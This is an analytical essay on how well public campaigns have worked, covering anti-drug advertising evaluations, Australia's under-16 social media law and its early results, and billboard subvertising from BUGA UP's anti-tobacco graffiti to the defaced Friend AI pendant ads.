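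Teenagers in Montana saw the advertisements three to five times a week. In the project's own survey, 96% of parents said they had discussed meth with their children. The project, the press and politicians credited the campaign with turning young people against the drug and reducing its use. The campaign clearly succeeded in drawing attention to the problem and in getting other states to start adopting the programme.

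David Erceg-Hurn, a doctoral student in psychology, disputed the rest. *Drugs, money, and graphic ads* (Erceg-Hurn, 2008) reviews the surveys that the project cited as proof of success. According to the Flathead Beacon, a Montana newspaper, he complained that the project emphasised favourable numbers and left unfavourable ones in the appendices. The University of Western Australia (2008), where he was studying, lists greater acceptance of drug use among the negative outcomes. The project's administrators called his review misleading.

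His most useful point, reported in Medical Xpress' *Success of anti-meth ads questioned by study* (2008), is that 97% of teenagers already thought meth was risky before the campaign began. The advertisements could hardly have raised that figure much. The high starting figure also weakens his case for a boomerang effect, because if only 3% of teenagers think a drug is safe, a few careless or joking answers can make that group look as if it has grown a lot. Without a comparison group, the surveys can't show whether the advertisements did harm or good.

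D. Mark Anderson, then a doctoral student in economics, used a stronger design. He compared meth use among Montana's teenagers with earlier trends there and with trends in other states. *New research shows massive ad campaign didn't reduce meth use* (University of Washington, 2010) reports that use was already declining before 2005 and that he found no discernible effect of the advertisements. Anderson thought earlier policing was a more likely cause of the decline. His study covers one state and a drug that few teenagers use, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it does not support the project's large claims.

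An experiment at Arizona State University produced results more favourable to graphic advertising. Researchers showed college students anti-meth advertisements with identical text and different pictures. Pictures that were only frightening did not change attitudes or behaviour immediately, while pictures that were also disgusting had more effect. JJIE's headline, *Meth Project Ads Effective at Preventing Drug Use, Study Says*, goes well beyond this result. The students were older than the Meth Project's audience of 12- to 17-year-olds, and the experiment could not test how they would respond if somebody offered them meth.

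Graphic advertising may also be least convincing to people who know the drug. In 2015, Australia's government spent $9 million on Ice Destroys Lives, a six-week campaign about crystal methamphetamine, or "ice". *Just not all ice users do that*, a study of how people perceived the campaign and what harm it might do, is named after the obvious objection to it. The share of Australians who named methamphetamine as the drug of most concern rose from 16% in 2013 to 40% in 2016, but news coverage of the drug was also increasing, so it is hard to say how much the advertisements contributed.

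### "Above the Influence"

After the poor evaluation, the federal drug policy office hired a new advertising agency and relaunched its campaign in 2005 as "Above the Influence". The new campaign had about half the original funding and no longer advertised to parents. Its commercials presented drugs as a threat to a teenager's independence and plans. One ended with the line "Getting messed up is just another way of leaving yourself behind."

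*Assessing Media Campaigns Linking Marijuana Non-Use with Autonomy and Aspirations* (Slater, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) found lower marijuana use among students who had seen the US government's national anti-drug campaign. The researchers had set out to test their own local campaign, "Be Under Your Own Influence", in 20 communities. When the government launched nearly the same message nationwide, they added a question about it to their surveys of 3,236 middle school students. About 8% of those who knew the national campaign took up marijuana, compared with 12% of those who didn't, according to Ohio State University's *National anti-drug campaign succeeds in lowering marijuana use, study suggests*.

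Those percentages imply that the odds of use were about 36% lower among students who knew the campaign. The paper's statistical model estimates that they were 74% lower, partly because it compares students with the same underlying tendency to use marijuana rather than whole groups. The paper also reports that use grew more slowly among students who knew the campaign, but the printed coefficient is positive, which would normally mean faster growth, so the difference at the final survey is the more reliable result.

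Even that depends on a single question about whether students had definitely seen the slogan. The campaign was already running when nearly all of them took the first survey. Only 32% of eligible students took part, and those who did seem to have been less likely than usual to have tried marijuana. Teenagers with ambitious plans may also be more likely to remember a slogan about ambition. Slater and colleagues reply that the earlier federal campaign looked neutral or harmful when researchers measured it by recall, so this method does not always make a campaign look effective. This is reasonable, but the earlier commercials may not have appealed to the same teenagers. Slater also had a stake in the idea. In 2003, senior staff from the drug policy office saw a presentation of the local campaign's strategy at a meeting of an advisory panel that Slater chaired.

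The local campaign provides better evidence for the message because researchers chose at random which communities received it. In an earlier trial with 16 communities, students took up marijuana more slowly where the campaign ran. In the second trial, the community posters and events had reduced marijuana use by the final survey, but the posters inside schools made no significant difference. Slater and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the national campaign, which 73% of students in the untreated group had definitely seen. Another possible explanation is that the message works less well than the first trial suggested.

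Carpenter and Pechmann (2011), in *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use*, avoided the recall problem by comparing the volume of advertising in 210 media markets with responses to the Monitoring the Future survey, much as Farrelly and colleagues had done for the truth campaign. Eighth-grade girls in markets with more advertising were less likely to use marijuana (odds ratio 0.67). The study found little sign of an effect on eighth-grade boys or on older students of either sex, as HealthDay's *Anti-drug message may reach young girls but not older ones* (2011) notes. One favourable result among six groups (three grades, two sexes) could be luck, but it could also be real, since a campaign to prevent first use should work best on students who haven't started.

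The White House (2012) cited both studies to defend the campaign, along with a third by Scheier, Grenard and Holtz (2011), *An Empirical Assessment of the Above the Influence Advertising Campaign*. Scheier and colleagues interviewed teenagers in shopping malls and found that those who knew the campaign had stronger anti-drug beliefs and used less marijuana. Their design is the weakest of the three because it can't establish whether the beliefs or the awareness came first. Together, the studies make it unlikely that "Above the Influence" backfired as its predecessor may have done, and suggest a modest benefit for some younger teenagers.

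### Blame, tone, source and law

The truth campaign blamed cigarette companies, while the anti-drug campaigns mostly warned teenagers about their own choices. It is unclear whether this difference explains why truth did better, because none of the anti-drug studies tested ads that blamed the sellers. The Real Cost, the later federal anti-smoking campaign, also appears to have succeeded with messages about health and addiction. That is evidence against the idea that the anti-drug campaigns did worse because they came from the government, although teenagers may trust officials more about tobacco than about marijuana.

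Researchers have tested tone more directly. The Arizona State experiment compared fear with disgust, and the local trials compared messages about independence with no campaign. Neither compared independence with fear, so the idea that "Above the Influence" improved on the old campaign because of its tone is still an inference from two campaigns that also differed in budget, agency and years. Grim images can't be the whole problem, since the truth campaign's best-known commercial featured 1,200 body bags.

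What the audience already did and believed may matter as much as any of these. A quarter of the students in the truth study smoked in 1999. Fewer than one in ten young people in the federal drug survey had used marijuana in the past month, and nearly all of Montana's teenagers already feared meth, so the anti-drug advertisers had fewer people to persuade and less new to tell them. This too is a guess after the fact, though it fits Hornik and Jacobsohn's suggestion that the federal commercials added little to what teenagers already heard at school and at home.

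The other large difference is supporting laws. Drink-driving campaigns often ran alongside new penalties and police checks, and anti-smoking campaigns alongside tax rises, but the federal anti-drug commercials did not announce a new law or a police crackdown. The closest thing to a test of outside support is the South Dakota study, where the support was school lessons. Anderson's suggestion that policing had already reduced meth use in Montana also supports the idea that enforcement helps, but he was explaining a decline that began before the advertisements and did not test policing and advertising together.

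## Parents' campaigns against social media

Unlike the anti-drug advertisers, who had no new law to support, the parents who campaigned against social media wanted one, and in Australia they got it. Since 10 December 2025, the largest platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The Australian campaign is the closest completed precedent for campaigns about AI chatbots, because the product is digital and many of the victims in the news were teenagers.

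### Six months from petition to law

Michael "Wippa" Wipfli, who co-hosts a breakfast show on the Sydney radio station Nova 96.9, and Rob Galluzzo, the founder of a production company, launched a petition called 36 Months on 20 May 2024. The name refers to the three years between 13, the platforms' usual minimum age, and 16, the minimum the two men wanted. The radio station's owner and News Corp Australia, the country's largest newspaper publisher, supported the campaign from the start, according to *Wippa and Galluzzo launch 36 Months to raise social media age* (Shapiro, 2024).

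The campaign had unusually easy access to politicians. The premier of New South Wales came to the studio on launch day, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the show an interview the next day (PM Transcripts, *Radio interview*, 2024). By 18 July, the campaign had more than 113,000 signatures and support from both main parties, and said that a change in policy "feels inevitable" (36 Months, 2024). The final count was 127,783 (Change.org, *The campaign that made Australia a world leader in protecting teens online*), so nearly nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first two months.

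The signatories were ordinary members of the public, but media professionals ran the campaign. 36 Months describes itself as a for-profit business that has never made a profit. Three corporate sponsors paid part of its costs and the founders paid the rest. The money went to contractors, including a publicist and a videographer.

News Corp began its own campaign, "Let Them Be Kids", in May 2024. Its newspapers told the stories of bereaved families, and Mel Pilling, an editor who helped lead the campaign, cried as she recalled them in Mediaweek's *‘This is their legacy’*. The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank, credits one father, Wayne Holdsworth, with getting the campaign started. His son Mac took his own life at 17 after falling victim to sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a person's sexual images.

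Campaigners used Mac's death to argue for a minimum age, although at 17 he was already above the limit they went on to win. A minimum age might still protect younger children from sextortion, but his death was at least as good an argument for policing blackmail or restricting how strangers can contact teenagers.

The politicians moved quickly. When the petition had about 100,000 signatures, the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised to raise the minimum age for social media to 16 within 100 days of taking office. AMI, a marketing industry body, quotes him as saying he couldn't understand any argument against it. In September Albanese announced that his government would legislate. It introduced the bill on 21 November, and Parliament passed it eight days later. A Senate committee took submissions for about a day and received some 15,000.

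YouGov polls found that 61% of Australians supported banning under-16s from social media in August 2024, and 77% in November. Most people were in favour before the government committed to a ban. The rise followed months of media coverage, but also endorsements from the leaders of both major parties, which often influence voters. The polls didn't measure how much the issue mattered to people, so they don't show whether many Australians would have changed their vote over it.

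### The Kids Online Safety Act

American parents with similar stories began campaigning earlier. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The bill set no minimum age, and its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to stop their design features from contributing to harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour among minors.

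Bereaved parents lobbied for the bill for more than two years, with help from Fairplay, a charity that opposes marketing to children. At a Senate hearing in January 2024 they held up photographs of their children, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, turned round and apologised to them. The Senate passed the bill in July by 91 votes to 3. The House of Representatives never voted on it that year, partly because some of its leaders feared that a duty of care would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

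In February 2026 the parents continued their publicity with the Lost Screen Memorial, an installation in Los Angeles that displayed the faces of 50 dead children on giant smartphones. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) illustrated its report on the next vote with a photograph of the memorial. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed a package of online safety bills by 267 to 117 at the end of June, but without the duty of care.

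On 5 August a Senate committee approved its own version, according to *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* (Campbell, 2026). It was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Both chambers have to pass the same text before it can become law.

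The parents have won large majorities in both chambers, but for different bills. This looks like the gap between policy attention and policy action that Yanovitzky found for drunk driving, although passing a bill in one chamber goes much further than holding a hearing. Members who voted for either bill can truthfully tell grieving parents that they voted for online safety. The remaining dispute is over the provision that would make the companies responsible for how they design their products.

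### Smartphone Free Childhood

The British campaign was the most grassroots of the three. Two mothers, Daisy Greenwell and Clare Fernyhough, started a WhatsApp group in February 2024 because neither wanted to be the only parent at her child's school who refused to buy a smartphone. Thousands of strangers joined within days and set up local groups. Their movement, Smartphone Free Childhood, asks parents to sign a pact not to give their children smartphones until they are at least 14, or social media until they are 16. The pact had about 100,000 signatures by early 2025.

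The pact changes behaviour through social norms and doesn't need a law. Parents who think every other child has a phone will probably buy one, but they may hold out if they can see that ten families in the same class have signed. Parents who sign were presumably the most reluctant to buy a phone anyway, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many purchases the pact has prevented.

British policy moved more slowly than Australia's. The Online Safety Act has required platforms to protect children from the most harmful material since July 2025, but it doesn't ban teenagers from having accounts. A backbench bill to restrict children's use of phones and social media lost most of its content before a debate in March 2025. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted for a ban on social media for under-16s, and the government announced a consultation on one. By June, Xinhua's *Australia's social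 media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) listed Britain among the countries that had moved towards similar legislation, along with France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye. The Australian campaign 36 Months also set up a British petition to support what it called parent-driven movements there.

Not all bereaved parents in Britain want to ban children from social media. Ian Russell's daughter Molly died at 14 in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. He has opposed an age limit and argued for stricter enforcement of the rules on harmful content. The remedy promoted by a campaign built on parents' stories therefore depends on which parents it features.

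### Parents, newspapers, parties and a book

In *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers and recommended no social media before 16. The Australian petition asked for the same minimum age two months later. The 36 Months campaign thanked Haidt, along with Holdsworth and other bereaved parents, in *Parent power brought this movement to the world stage* (2025).

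Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that his wife read the book and told him to do something. About a week before Wipfli launched the petition, Malinauskas's government asked a former chief justice to draft a state law. This suggests that Australia was likely to get some age limit even without 36 Months, though perhaps a lower one and only in one state.

News Corp had a financial dispute with Meta. In March 2024, two months before "Let Them Be Kids" began, Meta declined to renew agreements that had paid Australian publishers more than $200 million over three years. Tech Policy Press' *You've Been Murdoched* treats this as the main explanation for the campaign. A commercial motive doesn't make the families' accounts less true, but it may explain why the newspapers gave them so much space for so long. The Australian newspapers were running the campaign themselves, whereas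 MADD had to win over journalists who could have lost interest at any time.

An association of news publishers gave the campaign two first prizes in May 2026, partly for its role in bringing about the law, according to *News Australia's Let Them Be Kids campaign wins top INMA honours* (Lee, 2026). The prizes are weak evidence that the campaign helped bring about the law, because publishers have an interest in believing that newspapers can still change laws. The Australia Institute, which has no such interest, also calls the campaign one of the main drivers of the ban.

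Comparing Australia with the United States helps a little to explain why only Australia passed a law in 2024. Parents in both countries gave much the same testimony, and Haidt's book sold well in both, so neither factor can explain the difference. Australia had a newspaper group campaigning for a single simple measure and two party leaders competing to promise it before an election due by May 2025. A bill that both leaders support is also almost certain to pass there. In the United States, a determined minority or a reluctant Speaker can stop a bill that most legislators favour, and the constitution protects speech more strongly.

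The parents probably contributed most by making the law uncomfortable to oppose. Newspapers could not have run the campaign without them, and a politician who might have argued with News Corp would have been much less willing to argue with Holdsworth. But the law probably passed so quickly more because of the newspapers and the party leaders. This is a judgement about plausibility, since everything happened in one country within the same six months and nobody has measured each group's influence.

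### What has happened since December 2025

The most detailed results come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Its researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
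| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the age limit | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but children's use of social media hardly changed. Children can use YouTube and some other services without logging in, and some borrow accounts from friends or relatives. The law regulates accounts, so closing a child's account counts as a success even if the child watches the same videos while logged out.

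Beliefs about other families changed more than behaviour did. Fewer children thought everyone their age was on social media, and fewer parents felt pressure to conform. Smartphone Free Childhood tries to produce the same change with its pact. If the change in beliefs lasts, it could matter more than the early account closures, because the next group of 10-year-olds would have less reason to ask for an account.

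Support among parents didn't fall even though most children were still using the platforms. This doesn't measure what the campaigns achieved, because the "before" survey took place a year after the law passed and a month after the government began advertising it. It also can't be compared directly with the YouGov polls, which covered all adults.

The survey has no comparison group, since the law applies to the whole country. The children were also a few months older the second time, which would normally mean more accounts, so the true effect may be slightly larger than the table shows. But some children may have become less willing to admit to an account. The researchers found increases in messaging, gaming and the use of smaller platforms, but some of these increases involve very few children. Use of Kick, a video streaming service, rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, or from about two children to nine.

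Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* calls this the most important number in the survey. The centre advised the regulator on the study, and the regulator has since been preparing to take companies to court, so neither is neutral. But the figure comes from children, who had little reason to protect or blame the platforms. Some children had also got round the limit themselves, most notably by listing their age as 16 or over (37.1%).

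An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. According to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, although about two-thirds had come across some form of age check. Xinhua also reported that between 15% and 19% had used a fake account.

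Daily use was steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The law doesn't cover the oldest group, so they serve as a rough comparison. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger teenagers too, the law had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures show. The sample is too small to be confident of this.

The companies report much larger numbers. Social Media Today puts the total at about 4.7 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted in the first few months. Meta counted more than 750,000 of its own by August (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026) and 1,536,000 by 6 December 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). These totals are compatible with the surveys because one child can have several accounts and can open another when a platform closes the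 first.

The government responded in June by announcing that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand companies' internal documents, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. By October the regulator was preparing a court case against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not filed it, according to Stanciuc. Meta had argued in August that app stores or phone operating systems should check users' ages once for all services. In November the country's highest court heard Reddit's challenge to the law.

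A campaign can therefore win a law and still not have results a year later. Police already patrolling the roads enforced the American drink-driving laws, but Australia's age limit depends on companies that lose users by complying, and on a regulator that has to prove in court that they didn't try hard enough.

### Whether attention outran the evidence

In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter to Albanese calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". Some critics objected to how the campaign had worked. Mumbrella's *Don’t ban my kids from social media, they wouldn’t exist without it* argues that tragic stories crowded out the statistics, and that the public rarely heard from teenagers who had found friends or support online. *A ban, a billionaire and broken trust*, a cheekmedia newsletter, complains that Parliament rushed the law through without proper consultation,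 while years of recommendations on mental health went unanswered.

When the law passed, the evidence of harm was mostly correlational. Teenagers who used social media heavily were more likely to be depressed, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that most studies had found small or no effects and that he had mistaken correlation for cause. In 2023, the US Surgeon General treated the same uncertainty as a reason for caution, saying that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children.

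Better evidence was published after the vote. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed Australian adolescents from age 12 to 18. The risk was clearest for girls aged 12 and 13. Cunningham (2026), in *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media*, reports about 11 additional cases of high depressive symptoms for every 100 of these girls who used social media for two hours or more a day. Following the same children over time makes it easier to see whether heavy use or depression came first, but something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both.

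If the figure is right, it supports delaying social media for young teenagers, especially girls, but gives less support to an age limit of exactly 16. Research described in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) also supports a later start, though it suggests that parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions on access.

Supporters of the law reply that waiting also does harm. Researchers can't easily run a decisive trial, because a teenager who gives up social media alone is lonelier than one whose whole class gives it up. Governments have also acted on imperfect evidence before, as American regulators did with children's aspirin. But parents could easily replace aspirin with another medicine, whereas an age limit takes away something many teenagers value, and an isolated teenager may lose a lot.

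The argument for acting early justifies doing something about a product that may be harming children, but it doesn't show that an age limit is better than a duty of care, which would leave teenagers on the platforms while making the companies change what they see there. An age limit is easier to explain in a headline or on a petition, which probably helped it win.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compared the age limit to the minimum drinking age. The comparison is fair, since many teenagers drink but few people think shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. Researchers also credited drinking-age laws, among other laws, with reducing drunk-driving deaths, but Australia has no comparable result yet. Most children in the regulator's survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing after three months.

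One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it too early to call the policy a failure, and said the important question was whether it improves sleep and mental health and reduces self-harm. The regulator's evaluation will follow children for two years. But if most under-16s stay on the platforms, a finding that their mental health hasn't improved will provide very little evidence about whether social media was harming them.

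## Altered billboards and parody posters, from cigarettes to chatbots

Australia's bereaved parents had the support of the country's largest newspaper publisher. Forty-five years earlier, Sydney activists who wanted to end cigarette advertising had no such support and couldn't afford posters, so they altered the tobacco companies' own. They painted out some letters of a slogan, added others, and signed the result "BUGA UP", short for Billboard Utilising Graffitists Against Unhealthy Promotions. Since 2025, New Yorkers with marker pens, a London artist and two comedians have given AI advertising similar treatment, and somebody with a larger budget has rented billboards for a fictitious AI company.

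Subvertising of this kind can cost very little and photographs well, so it often gets into the news. Its effect on the people who see it is mostly unknown because hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

### Spray cans against cigarette billboards

Australia has banned cigarette commercials from radio and television since 1976 (Grace and Phillips, 2019, *11.3 Commonwealth (national) legislation*). *BUGA-UP (Billboard Utilizing Graffitists Against Unhealthy Promotions)*, an account by a surgeon who joined the group (Chesterfield-Evans, 1983), reports that tobacco companies responded by advertising more in other media, and that the government ignored a Senate committee that recommended a complete ban.

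Three activists, Bill Snow, Ric Bolzan and Geoff Coleman, started BUGA UP in 1979. Overland's *BUGA UP you’ve come a long way baby* (2012) explains that the name plays on the Australian expression "bugger up". Anyone could join by altering a billboard and signing it. Passers-by could tell from the signature that the altered billboards were connected and were not ordinary vandalism.

Activists altered cigarette billboards so that Dunhill became "Lunghill" and "New, Mild and Marlboro" became "New, Vile and a Bore". Garry Egger recalls in *The Radical Wing of Tobacco Control*, a Witness to the History of Australian Medicine discussion among veterans of the period, that the activists simply defaced billboards until a former advertising man told them to reverse the meaning of the message.

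At their busiest, the activists altered at least 50 billboards a week, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Billboard Utilising Graffitists Against Unhealthy Promotions (BUGA) campaigns against tobacco*. Advertisers moved the wording to the top, out of reach of a hand-held spray can, so the activists attached their cans to broomsticks. When advertisers moved the wording higher still, the activists launched small paint-filled balloons.

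The group kept no membership list, for legal reasons, so estimates of its size vary. In an interview for Deitz's *Cut and Paste*, a study of the group, member Peter Vogel recalled about 100 people, while Chesterfield-Evans wrote of hundreds. The public funded the campaign with cheques of $1 to $100. The donations paid for equipment, pamphlets and half the fine of any member who couldn't or wouldn't go to jail, but not for lawyers.

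In October 1980, BUGA UP launched a "Summer Offensive" against tobacco and alcohol billboards on government property in Sydney. One slogan was "Government Kill-boards". Vogel pointed out that the New South Wales government spent millions treating people made ill by these products, yet more than half of the advertisements were on its own railway stations and buses.

### Arrests as publicity

Chesterfield-Evans counted 38 arrests between 1980 and 1983, and five of those arrested were doctors. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives a figure of 20 to 30 members arrested over the whole campaign. Both figures could be right if police arrested some members more than once.

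The members used their trials to make speeches. Some argued that they had improved the billboards, and in one case a gallery owner agreed. Others claimed necessity, the defence available to a person who breaks into a burning house to save a child. The Australian magazine Simply Living reported that one defendant, Ansara, was likely to be acquitted on a technicality but persuaded the police to change the charge so that she could defend her actions. She then told the court that her mother had recently died of lung cancer.

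The courts were mostly lenient. BUGA UP's own index of press coverage records that a judge fined two members $235 each in February 1982 while saying he admired their motives. Chesterfield-Evans received a $20 fine in 1983 from a magistrate who broadly agreed with him, and a judge overturned the conviction the next year. Snow went to jail in 1981 for refusing to pay a fine. The index also includes hostile articles, in which advertisers called the activists "urban hooligans" and a threat to the rule of law.

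*BUGA UP Four Years On* (Chesterfield-Evans and O'Connor, 1988) reports that arrested members got more publicity from their cases than from the original billboards. Chesterfield-Evans told Deitz that the group got "two bites of the cherry", first when people laughed at a billboard and again when its author went to court. The tobacco companies may have drawn the same conclusion. Chesterfield-Evans and O'Connor repeat a rumour that companies in New South Wales had started asking the police not to press charges, which the industry would neither confirm nor deny.

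Repainted billboards stopped making the news once there were enough of them, so in 1983 the group repainted one in daylight outside Sydney's largest sports stadium and invited the tobacco companies to watch. More than 100 supporters turned up. Several police cars drove past, but nobody was arrested. According to a long-time member's comment on *When a leading public health historian claims to know more about your past than you do* (2021), a blog post by Simon Chapman, four film crews came, but only one channel, with very low ratings, broadcast the story in Australia that day. The campaign seems to have lost publicity because the police didn't intervene.

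When Philip Morris held a competition in 1981 to find an Australian Marlboro man, BUGA UP backed an entrant in a wheelchair who smoked through a hole in his throat, and distributed thousands of posters of him. Philip Morris tried and failed to have the poster banned, then named its winner at a private party. The parody appeared on the cover of the Medical Journal of Australia.

### BUGA UP and the advertising bans

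Chapman is the main source for the claim that BUGA UP helped to change the law. He knew the people and the politics well, and he was on the group's side. Deitz and others call him a founder, but he says in his blog post that he was only a supporter. He wrote "cancer" across a shopfront cigarette advertisement perhaps five times and never signed it.

Chapman wrote in a 2001 article, which Deitz quotes, that the BUGA UP campaign involved no more than 50 people and "probably did more than any other advocacy initiative" to change how Australians understood tobacco control. In *Agent of change* (2002), he recalls that people at parties used to avoid him because they thought he was probably a teetotaller who would soon ask them to turn the music down. BUGA UP made opposition to tobacco companies seem funny and rebellious, and it attracted people who disliked big business more than they disliked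 smoking. The truth campaign appealed to American teenagers in much the same way two decades later.

Chapman also argues that the activists made other campaigners look moderate. Once doctors were going to court for spray-painting billboards, a medical association could ask for a total advertising ban without seeming extreme. At the discussion among veterans, he said the Australian Medical Association had previously asked only for more information but later began to call for new laws in its submissions. Early on, people had also sent him messages that BUGA UP would "ruin everything", but before long he was hearing that the group should do more.

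This testimony comes from one side, years later, and no survey from the time tests it. The timing partly supports it. In March 1983, about two and a half years after the Summer Offensive, New South Wales banned cigarette advertising on government property. This was nearly what the activists had demanded, but the state's health minister also wanted a ban and had to overcome the transport minister's opposition.

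Tobacco in Australia's *11.0 Background* describes a national bill of 1989 that would have covered billboards. The government amended it to ban cigarette advertising in locally produced newspapers and magazines, and left billboards to the states. Tobacco billboards disappeared only in the mid-1990s (the Global Nonviolent Action Database gives September 1994), so they were among the last tobacco advertisements to go, although BUGA UP had attacked them for 15 years. If the group sped up the bans, it probably did so by changing what politicians and health organisations were willing to say, rather than by making billboards too expensive to maintain. One newspaper put the cost to outdoor advertisers at half a million dollars in a year, which the tobacco companies could evidently afford.

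Others also worked for the bans, including cancer charities, which had been lobbying since the 1960s. Victoria combined its ban on outdoor advertising and sponsorship with a higher tobacco tax that paid for a new health promotion foundation. Chapman rejects the idea that any one person could have turned public opinion against smoking, and compares the industry's experience to being "pecked to death by ducks".

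Another group was MOP UP, the Movement Opposed to the Promotion of Unhealthy Products, which Chapman did help to found. Its members wrote letters complaining that the comedian Paul Hogan, who appeared in advertisements for Winfield cigarettes, was an idol to children. The Medical Republic's *How satirists with spray cans defeated Big Tobacco* recounts that the advertising industry's own standards council ruled in 1980, 19 months after the complaint, that Hogan had to be removed from the advertisements. The group had a few hundred dollars in the bank. The ruling was a smaller victory than a ban, but it is much clearer who was responsible for it.

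The technique spread to Britain, where activists were painting cigarette posters by 1982, and to Canada, where the magazine Adbusters had published instructions for building the broomstick device by 1996. Adbusters opposed consumer culture in general, so it had no particular law to campaign for. The British network Brandalism put some 600 unauthorised posters into advertising spaces in Paris before the 2015 climate conference. Neither group achieved anything like the 1983 decision in New South Wales, where a government did what activists had asked for in their graffiti.

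### Graffiti on the Friend advertisements

On 25 August 2025 a start-up called Friend began advertising a $129 pendant on the New York subway. The pendant listens to its wearer's conversations and sends messages about them. The advertisements were mostly white space, with lines such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans". Friend ran 11,000 of them, according to *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti* (Roytburg, 2025). Avi Schiffmann, the company's 22-year-old founder, told Roytburg that they had cost $1 million. A New York Times report, republished by The Star as *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), puts the cost slightly lower.

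Within days people were writing on the advertisements. Some messages attacked the product ("make a real friend") and others attacked surveillance, AI's effect on the planet, or chatbots that encourage suicide. Nobody organised or paid for this, so it was more grassroots than BUGA UP, but it also had no common signature and no demand. A website that let visitors deface a virtual copy of the advertisement collected nearly 6,000 entries in under a week.

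Schiffmann was delighted by the graffiti and said he had left the white space for it. "The audience completes the work," he told Roytburg. But in Roytburg's review of the device, published two days later as *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (2025), he admits, "I wasn't sure it would happen." He had probably hoped for a reaction and then described the one he got as his plan. He had some warning, since comments on his launch video a year earlier had compared the product to dystopian television.

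The sales figures give little support to the idea that the outrage paid off. By 1 October Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped 1,000, for revenue of roughly $348,000. The New York Times gave the total as about 3,100. Suppose that the advertising produced every one of those sales, which is as favourable to Schiffmann as the numbers allow:

$1,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ $333 of advertising for each $129 pendant

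The true figure is worse if some buyers ordered a pendant before the campaign, which they presumably did, since the device had started shipping in July. Schiffmann said he didn't have much money left. But these figures cover only the first weeks of the campaign, and he expected to sell far more once shops stocked the pendant. His first post about the backlash had more than 25 million views, which a founder who needs investors may value more than early sales.

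The figures don't show that the graffiti hurt Friend either. Showing that would require sales figures from a city where the company advertised and nobody wrote on the posters, or at least weekly figures from before and after the graffiti started. The device also had problems. Roytburg found that it often couldn't hear her, and it forgot her name after a week and a half.

Cigarette brands that BUGA UP targeted, such as Marlboro, were already well known in Australia, so their makers gained nothing from being named in news stories about cancer. Friend, by contrast, was little known. Each photograph of a defaced poster introduced the company to people who might not otherwise have heard of it, at no cost beyond the advertising space it had already bought.

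### Satire that looked like advertising

Artisan, which sells software that writes sales emails, used provocative advertising before Friend did. In December 2024 it put up billboards in San Francisco reading "Stop Hiring Humans". Broke-Ass Stuart (2025), a San Francisco publication, reports that public reaction was 99% negative and that Google searches for the company rose sharply. It gives no search figures, and the percentage is an impression, not a poll result.

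Billboards for another company, Replacement.AI, appeared in New York's Times Square in late September 2025 and in San Francisco's Castro district in October. SFist's *Fake Satirical Startup Replacement AI Puts Up Haunting Billboards in SF’s Castro* (2025) quotes one of them: "AI does your daughter’s homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." It also included an assurance that all this was legal. A second carried a message thanking artists for donating their life's work.

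The company was fictional, but it had a website that said humans were no longer necessary and advertised a children's chatbot called Humbert, after the narrator of *Lolita*. After a year of real slogans like Artisan's, some people thought the billboards were genuine. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* describes a Reddit thread in which users earnestly discussed the advertisement until others pointed out that it was a joke.

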